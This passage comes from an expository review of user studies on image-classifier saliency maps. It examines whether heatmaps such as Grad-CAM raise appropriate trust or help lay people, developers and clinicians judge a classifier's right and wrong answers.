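4. Ask which network seems more reliable, and score the answer ±2 for "clearly", ±1 for "slightly" and 0 for "equally".

VGG-16 scored +1.00 on average with Guided Backpropagation maps and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps. Both networks gave the same correct answer, so the workers picked the more accurate one from the maps alone.

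Selvaraju and colleagues report no spread for these averages, but the rating scale limits it. For an average of +1.00, the standard deviation is at most 1.73, which occurs when three quarters of the ratings are +2 and the rest are −2. With 54 independent ratings, the standard error would then be 0.24, so the preference for VGG-16 would still be four standard errors above zero. The gap of 0.27 between the two kinds of map is less certain. Its standard error would be 0.32 under the same assumptions, and 0.19 even with a standard deviation of 1.

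So most of the preference for VGG-16 already appeared with Guided Backpropagation. This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change when a network's weights are random. The workers may have responded to the design of the two networks rather than to what the networks had learned. AlexNet's first layer has large filters that move four pixels at a time, while VGG-16 has small filters that move one pixel at a time, so VGG-16's maps probably look finer. Repeating the test with untrained versions of both networks would show how much of the preference comes from their design.

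The study also compared only one pair of networks. If people prefer crisper maps, and crispness is unrelated to accuracy, the more accurate network still has an even chance of being preferred. Testing more pairs of networks could solve this problem, but adding workers can't. Because both networks were right on every picture, the study also can't show whether maps would make workers more suspicious of wrong answers.

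### Higher ratings for less accurate networks

In a comparison by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, neater maps came from less accurate networks. They trained the same network design in three ways: ordinary training; adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes chosen to mislead the network; and adversarial training with an added step that blurs some of the feature maps inside the network.

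The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They saw plain gradient maps for ten pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ten from CIFAR-10. They did not know which network each map came from. For each map, they rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they saw maps from all three networks side by side and chose the most comprehensible one.

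| Training | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Mean trust rating | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.14 | 58% |

People trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about 10 points more accurate on both collections. Trust differed by more than a point, which is far too much to be chance, even if we count each student as a single observation. The participants' comments suggest a reason. They often called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy", and one comment favoured the blurred version because it "better matches the object".

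Their trust may have been justified. On CIFAR-10 pictures altered to mislead the networks, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 4.8%, while the adversarially trained networks stayed near 54%. The networks with the neater maps are therefore the better choice for someone who expects such attacks. On ordinary pictures, however, people gave higher ratings to the less accurate network, so the 2016 result doesn't show that people can generally recognise the more accurate classifier by its maps.

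The blurred version won more than twice as many votes as plain adversarial training, but its average trust rating was only 0.06 higher. A map can win by a wide margin without making much difference to anyone's trust if most people find it slightly clearer. Bhusal and colleagues report a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for the 0.06 gap, which is hard to reconcile with standard deviations of about 1 unless nearly everyone gave both kinds of map the same ratings. The winning maps' average trust rating was 3.14, close to the middle of the scale, so participants were roughly neutral.

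### Votes between maps

Later papers on new saliency methods often still referred to "trust" but no longer compared classifiers. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, showed 250 ImageNet pictures to 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning. Each picture came with a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map for VGG-16. The participants knew the picture's class and chose the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same". For each picture, the team split one point among the three options according to the 13 answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. The team concluded that Grad-CAM++ "invokes greater trust in the model".

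Both maps explained the same network, so there was no better classifier to pick. The team had also chosen the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best, so participants would rarely have had a reason to distrust it. They could, however, judge how well each map fitted the object. Grad-CAM++ aims to cover whole objects, including several of the same class, whereas Grad-CAM often marks only a part, so it is unsurprising that people thought Grad-CAM++ described the object better.

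A vote measures plausibility because voters see the photograph and the maps, but not how the classifier behaves when the photograph changes. They have to compare each map with their own idea of what matters in the picture. If a classifier recognizes a boat by the water around it, a map that faithfully highlights the water would probably lose.

In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) held a similar vote. For each of 250 pictures, ten people with no background in the field chose which of six maps gave the most insight into the object, or answered "not sure", for a total of 2,500 votes. SS-CAM is a variant of Score-CAM, which runs the classifier on the parts of the picture that each feature map marks and weights the feature map by the resulting class score. SS-CAM averages this score over several noisy copies of either the feature map (version 1) or the masked picture (version 2). The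 team also computed two scores on VGG-16 for 2,000 other randomly chosen pictures: the average drop in the classifier's confidence when the map dims the unmarked parts of the picture, and the share of the map's importance inside a box around the object.

| Map | Votes | Average drop (lower is better) | Importance inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-CAM, version 2 | 20.60% | 90.17% | 39.70% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 16.84% | 90.92% | 40.13% |
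| Score-CAM | 14.92% | 90.07% | 40.10% |
| SS-CAM, version 1 | 14.60% | 89.01% | 40.27% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.44% | 89.76% | 40.16% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.76% | 89.69% | 39.95% |
| Not sure | 8.84% | – | – |

Wang and colleagues interpret the votes as evidence of greater human trust, but the winner received just over a fifth of them. The two maps with the most votes also had the worst average drops, and the winner had the least importance inside the box. The scores differ too little to prove that people preferred less faithful maps, and the team used fewer noisy copies for the scores than for the vote. Still, version 2 received twice as many votes as Grad-CAM, with no sign in the scores that it described the classifier better.

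Researchers have asked people directly about trust in at least one study. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a network to list the LEGO bricks visible in a photograph. Ten people each chose ten times between a LIME map and a Grad-CAM map, picking the one that made them trust the system more. On average, 80% preferred Grad-CAM.

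Cian and colleagues didn't tell participants what the network had predicted, because they didn't want correct or incorrect answers to sway the vote. This made the comparison between the maps cleaner, but it also meant that participants couldn't tell whether the network was any good, which is what their trust should depend on. It isn't clear that the network deserved much trust. It answered 84.71% of the yes-or-no questions about bricks correctly, but each picture contained at most 10 of the 85 brick types, so a network that always answered "no" would have been right at least 88% of the time. Because such a network would be useless, accuracy is also a poor measure for this task.

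Votes are also limited as evidence of whether maps raise trust, because they compare one map with another, never with no map. The winning map may raise trust, leave it unchanged, or lower it less than the losing map does.

### Good maps, bad maps and no maps

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, included a group that saw no explanations. They showed 60 students photographs of cats and dogs, with answers that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as a classifier's. They also drew the explanations by hand, as red boxes over parts of the picture. "Strong" explanations marked distinguishing features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and "weak" ones marked the background or an indistinct patch of fur. Fourteen other people had rated the drawings beforehand, and the researchers revised or dropped any drawing that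 fewer than 80% of these raters judged as intended.

Each student saw strong explanations, weak ones or none, from a system that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. The student reviewed 40 pictures with the system's answers and said whether each answer was right.
2. The student saw 50 new pictures without answers or explanations, and predicted for each whether the system would classify it correctly.
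3. The student estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage.

Step 2 measures perceived accuracy indirectly, through the share of pictures that a student expected the system to get right, and step 3 measures it directly. The team took each measure and subtracted the accuracy that the student had observed.

Weak explanations made students underestimate the system's accuracy. In the predictions, students with weak explanations gave significantly lower estimates than students with strong explanations or none, and the type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variation in the error. In the direct estimates, the type of explanation accounted for 13.0% of the variation, and students with weak explanations did significantly worse than those with none. Students with strong explanations did not perceive the system as more accurate than students without explanations did. The same pattern held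 at both levels of accuracy.

The study had 20 students per type of explanation, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that good maps never raise trust. The task also left little room for such an effect. Anyone can see whether "cat" is the right answer, and students without explanations already estimated the accuracy fairly well. Someone using a classifier for skin lesions can't check its answers this way and might rely more on how sensible the maps look.

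Nourani and colleagues point out that a weak explanation can still be faithful, for example if a real classifier uses the grass behind the dog. Showing such an explanation would make people underestimate the classifier's accuracy on pictures like those they had already seen. But their doubt could be justified for other pictures, since a classifier that relies on grass may fail on a dog indoors. So whether the loss of trust is a mistake depends on which pictures people plan to use the classifier on.

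The experiment also provided weak evidence of an effect in the other direction. Students tended to rate the explanations as more meaningful when the system was more accurate, although this difference was not significant ($p$ = 0.08). If the effect is real, people's ratings of a map depend partly on whether the answer beside it is right.

### When more trust makes people less accurate

A rise in trust is an improvement only if people trust the right answers. Let $q$ be the share of the classifier's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that people accept, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. In a task with two options, someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the correct one, so people's own accuracy is

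$$A = q\,a + (1-q)(1-r)$$

Suppose that without maps people accept 80% of a classifier's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Maps might raise both figures by 10 points, to 90% and 50%, or they might help people tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by changing the figures to 85% and 35%.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy, classifier right 70% of the time | People's accuracy, classifier right 40% of the time |
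|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 80% | 40% | 74% | 68% |
| Maps raise all acceptance | 90% | 50% | 78% | 66% |
| Maps help tell answers apart | 85% | 35% | 79% | 73% |

If acceptance rises by the same amount $t$ for right and wrong answers, people's accuracy changes by $(2q-1)\,t$, which is a gain when the classifier is right more than half of the time and a loss when it is right less often. The people in the second row accept more answers than those in the first but are no better at recognising errors, and an instruction to accept more often could have had the same effect. A classifier that is right 70% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on unusual pictures, so extra trust lowers accuracy on those pictures.

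*Appropriate trust* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so it requires a high $a$ and a low $r$. The gap between $a$ and $r$ is 40 points in the first two rows and 50 in the third. In the HIVE study, it was only about 5 points for people shown Grad-CAM maps of birds. Researchers can measure this gap with ratings and votes only if they collect them separately for right and wrong answers.

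Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the example of the 70% classifier, maps that make people accept both right and wrong answers more often improve accuracy by 4 points, but they also raise the share of all cases in which people accept a wrong answer from 12% to 15%. If people use the classifier to decide which mushrooms to eat, the maps could do more harm than good.

### Picking mushrooms

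*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) used that task. In an online game, 410 participants decided which mushrooms to pick for a meal with the help of an app. The app ran a real ResNet-50 classifier, and the researchers selected some pictures that it classified correctly and some that it got wrong. Everyone saw a ranked list of likely species, with each one's probability and whether it was edible. Half the participants also saw a Grad-CAM map and the most similar example pictures (nearest neighbours). Independently of this, half read a short introduction to how the system worked.

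People who saw the explanations made more correct decisions and, according to Leichtmann and colleagues, showed more appropriate levels of trust. The introduction had no detectable effect, and neither did prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI. The finding about trust is more informative than the one about decisions, because if most of the app's answers were right, people could have made more correct decisions just by accepting its answers more often.

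The team repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Linz, where visitors walked through an artificial forest, scanned model mushrooms with a tablet and consulted the same app. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's overview of the project, reports results for 328 visitors. The explanations again led to more correct decisions, but some of the earlier results for self-reported trust did not recur. A study that used only a questionnaire could therefore have reached different conclusions at the two sites.

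Neither experiment shows that the heatmaps were responsible, because the explanations always included the nearest neighbours too. Most festival visitors who talked to the team about the explanations said they had looked mainly at the neighbours. The team therefore ran another online experiment, with 501 people, to test Grad-CAM, nearest neighbours and a new kind of explanation separately (*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*). The new explanations linked the highlighted areas to concepts related to mushrooms. Overall, the nearest neighbours improved decisions most.

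The researchers also sorted the explanations by the impression they made. For example, a Grad-CAM map that highlights the mushroom's cap might be reassuring, while one that highlights odd parts of the background might raise doubts. They expected explanations to help most when right answers came with reassuring explanations and wrong answers came with worrying ones. Nearest neighbours and the concept-based explanations were particularly effective in these cases. But a reassuring explanation for a wrong answer can lead people to eat the wrong mushroom.

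## Do maps help people judge the classifier's answers?

In the first two mushroom experiments, participants saw heatmaps together with similar example pictures, so nobody could tell how the heatmaps alone affected their decisions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had already tested heatmaps and examples separately. Their participants saw a photograph with a classifier's answer and its confidence score, and decided whether the answer was right. The team counted correct decisions and didn't ask about trust.

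### Accepting or rejecting an answer

The classifier was ResNet-34, which gets 73.31% of ImageNet pictures right. The 320 participants were lay people who had passed attention checks. Of these, 161 judged ImageNet pictures and 159 judged Stanford Dogs, a part of ImageNet with 120 breeds. The procedure was:

1. Assign each person to one of five groups of at least 30 people. One group sees only the confidence score. The others also see a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a classifier-independent map, or the three most similar training images of the class that the classifier named.
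2. Give the person five practice questions with feedback.
3. Before each test question, show a short definition of the named class and three sample pictures.
4. Show the photograph, the answer, the confidence score and the group's explanation, and let the person accept or reject the answer.
5. Repeat for 30 test pictures, without feedback.

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of a picture that gives the highest class score when the rest is hidden. The test pictures were an even mix of three kinds: photographs that ResNet-34 classified correctly, photographs that it got wrong, and adversarial images, whose small alterations had misled it. These are the mean accuracies on the whole mix, with the standard deviation across people in brackets:

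| What people saw besides the answer | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% (8.25) | 61.71% (11.39) |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.58% (8.11) | 60.56% (9.27) |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% (6.88) | 56.67% (10.57) |
| Score and classifier-independent map | 72.06% (7.63) | 61.67% (10.87) |
| Score and three training images | 76.08% (5.86) | 57.20% (10.58) |

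On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made a difference of 0.14 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. People with training images did significantly better than people with either Grad-CAM or the classifier-independent map. On dogs, people with Extremal Perturbation maps or training images did significantly worse than people with the score alone.

Two thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong, so someone who rejected every one would have scored about 67%. The ImageNet groups scored 5 to 9 points above that, and all the dog groups scored below it.

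The classifier-independent map is the most informative control here. It came from PoolNet, a network trained to mark the most noticeable object in a picture, so it is the same whichever class ResNet-34 predicts. A heatmap can help people without showing them anything about the classifier, for instance by drawing attention to a small bird among leaves so that they can check the label themselves. If Grad-CAM had beaten the confidence score alone, this could have been why. Only a lead over PoolNet would suggest that people had learned something useful about ResNet-34, and Grad-CAM had no significant lead over PoolNet on either set of pictures.

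### The same people on ordinary photographs

The results look better for heatmaps if we leave out the adversarial images and weight the rest by how common they are in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the unaltered photographs by the classifier's confidence and by whether it was right, then took the weighted average of people's accuracy across the groups. People shown only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people shown heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. An automatic rule that accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.55 reached 80.79%.

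Heatmap users did better than users with the score alone on ordinary photographs, but not on the mixed set. Their answers before weighting help explain this. The table uses equal numbers of right and wrong classifier answers and excludes adversarial images. The gap is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers that they accepted.

| What people saw | ImageNet: right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap | Dogs: right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap |
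|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 85.62% | 39.20% | 46.42 | 75.14% | 58.29% | 16.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 40.62% | 48.52 | 77.85% | 60.53% | 17.32 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67% | 39.69% | 46.98 | 79.03% | 67.52% | 11.51 |
| Classifier-independent map | 83.77% | 39.58% | 44.19 | 71.17% | 53.82% | 17.35 |
| Three training images | 89.28% | 36.67% | 52.61 | 79.56% | 66.99% | 12.57 |

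With Grad-CAM, people accepted slightly more of both the right and the wrong answers. This helps on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where most of the classifier's answers are right, but not on a set where two thirds are wrong. In the largest category of ImageNet answers, those that were right and given with high confidence, people accepted 92.23% with the score alone and 98.02% with Grad-CAM. Each percentage is based on about 100 decisions, so the difference is a little under two standard errors.

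The classifier-independent map, which uses no information from ResNet-34, also accounts for part of the gain. People shown this map accepted 95.69% of the confident right answers. In the weighted results, all the heatmap groups were roughly 6 to 8 points above the automatic rule, compared with 4 points for the score alone. People therefore gained about 2 points from the classifier-independent map.

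On ordinary dog pictures, the automatic rule reached 81.14% accuracy. People shown the score alone or any heatmap did worse, and people shown training images reached 82.88%. Lay people often can't tell similar breeds apart, and a map that marks a dog's head doesn't show which breed it is. On adversarial dog pictures, every kind of explanation tended to make people accept more of the classifier's wrong answers.

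Nguyen and colleagues suggest why showing people training images worked well on ImageNet. When the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, people can spot the mistake by looking at three pictures of lorikeets, which have different plumage. A heatmap marks the bird whether the label is right or wrong.

They also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used training images averaged 76.67%. The gap is large for such small groups, but no researchers worked with the score alone, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

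### Predicting what the classifier will do

People who check a classifier before its release, by contrast, need to know how it will behave on new pictures. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar training images and the network's results on them. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps for those training images. Independently of this, half saw the network's scores.

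Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, and participants without maps predicted 55.1% ($p$ = 0.045). Over 14 pictures, the difference is less than one extra correct prediction. The scores had no significant effect, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people felt.

Both groups predicted the network's answers less accurately than someone who always answered "yes, it will detect the animal." That person would have been right 71% of the time, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Participants couldn't know this proportion, but their answers suggest that they mostly looked for the animal themselves and assumed the network would agree. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

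The small gain from the maps seems to come entirely from images the network got wrong. When the network missed an animal, participants with maps predicted the miss 43.8% of the time. The average for all participants was 36.7%, so with groups of equal size, those without maps must have scored about 30%. For false detections, the same calculation gives 49% with maps and 45% without. When the network was right, both groups scored about 79%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to compare these cases, so I would treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

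The maps also changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. For example, a heatmap can't mark darkness, so if a network fails on dark pictures, the map may lead people to look for the cause in the animal's ears.

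### Maps that contain the answer

One possible reason for such modest results is that the maps were poor. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to rule this out with an "oracle", a set of artificial maps that they drew by simple rules to reveal the correct response. They recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience, excluded one who had misunderstood the directions, and gave the others two tasks:

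- **Model selection.** Two ResNet-18 networks are supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels. The other was trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains and buses. Participants study 32 examples and then judge which network is more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures. Three further questions ask which one a company should use.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants see the answer of the correctly trained network for a picture, and predict whether it will change when a large rectangle of the picture is blurred.

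Some participants saw maps only while they studied the examples, and others saw them during the test as well.

| Maps | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
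| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

Im and colleagues compared each kind of map with no map, making six comparisons per task. They required a $p$-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to allow for the number of comparisons. No result met this threshold. The closest was SmoothGrad during the test, which lowered accuracy in model selection by 19 points ($p$ = 0.010).

With about six people in each group, the study can't rule out a useful effect. The published 95% intervals are about ±10 points, and they match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, it is surprising that people shown the oracle maps in model selection chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time, because the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the better one. People had to work out the rule behind the maps from examples, and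 many came up with a different rule.

Participants' written comments after the test suggest that maps can also distract. The blur task has an easy pattern to spot, which is that blurring doesn't change the network's answer if the network detects no train or bus in the original picture. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a $p$-value of about 0.002, although this was one of several things the team looked at. People who had maps during the test mostly wrote about reading each map, whereas people who had seen maps only with the examples more often compared the new picture with similar ones.

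### Random maps and the ages of faces

In a much larger experiment, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020, *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*) randomly assigned 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to different versions of a task in which they guessed people's ages from photographs. Each version had about 83 workers and 830 guesses. In most versions, workers saw a neural network's guess before making their own, and in some they also saw a map.

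All the maps came with guesses from the same accurate network, so the groups differed only in the map. "Strong" maps were Integrated Gradients maps for that network and mostly marked the eyes and wrinkles. "Spurious" maps came from a second network, trained on pictures whose background brightness revealed the age, and often marked the background. "Random" maps were blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any network.

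| Version | Mean error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Network alone | 8.5 |
| Person with the network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from an "AI named Pat", no map | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's guess reduced people's error by more than a year and a half. Adding a map made no significant difference, whether the map was strong, spurious or random. People who were introduced to the network as a teammate called Pat, and told nothing about how it worked, had the same average error as people shown the strong maps.

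The three kinds of map did rank in the order one would hope for, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few months. Chu and colleagues collected enough guesses to have a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year.

Spurious and random maps also had no significant effect on people's trust in the network, even when its guess was poor. The team measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the network's. Workers also rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations were, giving the random maps 4.71 out of 7 and the strong maps 5.37. Some noticed that the maps marked the wrong places but still used the network's guesses because the ages seemed about right.

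Relying on the guesses was sensible in this case, because they came from an accurate network. Worryingly, the same people would probably have relied on a network that actually used the wall behind the face. Age may also be an unfavourable test for heatmaps, since most people already know that wrinkles matter. They need to know how many years to add for a wrinkle, which a map doesn't show.

### Doctors and biased classifiers

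Doctors have more to gain from a good explanation and know much more about the pictures. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. Two medical news outlets, HealthDay (2023) and The Hospitalist, describe the design. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. For the cases with AI, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

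With a standard model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline, but the baseline had no AI, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanations alone. With biased predictions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The result for the biased model is more relevant here, because one of the main reasons for making saliency maps is to expose classifiers that rely on the wrong evidence.

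In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues had dermatologists diagnose skin lesions in successive phases. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, was 66.2% unaided and 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve it further ($p$ = 0.34, 116 participants), although trust and confidence rose. A questionnaire about trust alone would therefore have made the explanations look much more helpful than the diagnoses did.

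The same group reported a better result in a 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations as well ($p$ = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. A sign test, which counts only how many improved and how many got worse, gives a $p$-value of about 0.08, so the evidence depends partly on the size of the individual changes. Both studies used explanations modelled on the way dermatologists reason, so neither result applies directly to a plain heatmap.

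The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but only the first increase was significant. The review rated this study and seven others, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

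Explanations may help doctors more if they show why the classifier is uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, developed a method that shows which features make a prediction uncertain. In their study with medical experts, these explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone. Appropriate trust requires this change, but confidence isn't the same as accuracy, as the first melanoma study found.

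### When maps help

Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. It includes only studies that measured people's accuracy, speed or actions, and leaves out ratings of trust and preference. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found harm in at least one. Many studies appear in two of these counts, and only about half of all the studies reported statistical tests, so the totals are weak evidence of how large or reliable the effects are. Müller puts more weight on the conditions in which each effect appeared.

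Whether maps help depends mostly on the task. They helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the classifier. People with maps more often noticed that a classifier relied on something irrelevant, and were less willing to recommend a biased one for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify pictures themselves, whether the pictures show everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. The few positive results mostly came from comparisons with random guessing.

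Müller's explanation for the difference is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not how the classifier interpreted it. Knowing the location helps someone who suspects that a classifier reads the caption of a photograph, but someone choosing between two kinds of fox already knows that the fox is the relevant part. Three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which Müller describes, fit this account well. In each, people had to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped them when the classifier was biased and when it correctly told similar leaves apart, but not when it confused two similar species of fox.

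Whether maps help also depends on whether the classifier is right. Maps tend to help more with the classifier's wrong answers when people are studying the classifier, but only with its right answers when people are judging the picture, and then they can also lead people to repeat its mistakes. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' accuracy when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

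Detailed figures from two of the experiments above fit this pattern. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants about the network's behaviour, and the gain came from cases where the network was wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about the label, Grad-CAM users accepted more right answers but didn't reject more wrong ones. Müller's review includes both experiments, so they don't independently confirm her conclusion.

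The experiment by Im and colleagues, which isn't in the review, looks like an exception because people were studying the classifiers and maps still didn't clearly help. This may be because the worse network had learned from wrong labels. In an earlier study that Müller cites, maps helped people judge classifiers that relied on misleading correlations, but not classifiers trained on wrong labels. If a network has learned to call cars buses, its map still marks the car, which looks reasonable.

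There is less evidence on how the type of image affects the usefulness of maps. Müller concludes from her team's experiment with 5% segments that maps are easier to use when one object defines the class, although the Grad-CAM segments in that experiment worked best for indoor scenes. Maps also became less useful as the features that separate two classes became more alike.

In several studies, people judged the classifier's answers about as well with distorted maps or maps of the background as with well-placed ones. In one study, well-placed maps led people to agree with the classifier whether or not it was right. Adding information about what the classifier had recognised in the marked area, such as similar training images, worked better than the map alone in every study Müller found that tried it.

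### Would trained users do better?

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that most of these experiments test beginners. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used lay people, and only about 9% used experts in the subject of the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues gave participants five practice questions, and Chu and colleagues gave them a short written guide. A radiologist who uses the same classifier every day and later learns the correct diagnoses could discover what its maps look like when its answer is wrong, which someone who judges 30 pictures without feedback cannot do.

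The conditions of online studies can also lower performance. In a 2025 study of radiographers and students, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants used their own devices, saw the images of each examination one at a time and could not go back. Their accuracy was lower than expected. The researchers point out that radiographers at work would look at all the images before deciding.

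Some evidence supports the reply. Professional developers told interviewers that maps help them form and test hypotheses about a classifier's faults. They do this work over many pictures and with other tools. Maps also seem to work well for teaching. In two studies that Müller describes, people learned to distinguish similar categories with maps as feedback and then did better on a test.

Other evidence suggests that expertise alone doesn't make the maps helpful. The five researchers with Grad-CAM did no better than lay people, and the people with machine-learning experience struggled even with maps that contained the answer. Clinicians know how to read the pictures, but explanations still didn't protect them from a biased model. Chu and colleagues concede that extensive training might have changed their result, but they cite earlier work on a different task, in which training people to read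 saliency explanations didn't improve performance when the model's predictions were visible too.

However, none of these experts had spent weeks with maps from one classifier, so the reply remains largely untested. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last several days or weeks. Such a study could randomly assign doctors to use the same classifier with or without maps, tell them the correct diagnosis after each case, and track how often they accept the classifier's right and wrong answers over the weeks.

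## Do computed scores and human results agree?

A user study with doctors can take weeks, while a deletion score takes a few minutes to compute, so researchers who propose a new saliency method often report computed scores without a user study. This is reasonable only if maps with better scores also help people more. A few studies have checked this by running both kinds of test on the same maps.

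### Three methods and one classifier

A preregistered experiment from 2025 compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME maps for ResNet-50. The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one method. The main analyses cover 166 people. After some instructions and two practice rounds, each person completed 12 rounds, one for each of 12 ImageNet classes:

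1. Study three photographs of the class with their saliency maps.
2. Estimate the percentage of pictures of this class that the classifier gets right.
3. Say which of six further photographs of the class it will classify correctly.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction and trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
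| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error of the accuracy estimates, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for further photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the ratings differed significantly between methods. Accuracy estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, by 2.2 and 3.2 points. Predictions for further photographs were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME, but not significantly better than with Guided Backpropagation. In their preregistration, the researchers had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best on both ratings and performance.

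The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that Grad-CAM helped. ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ImageNet pictures right. If the photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 24% of the time, less often than any of the groups.

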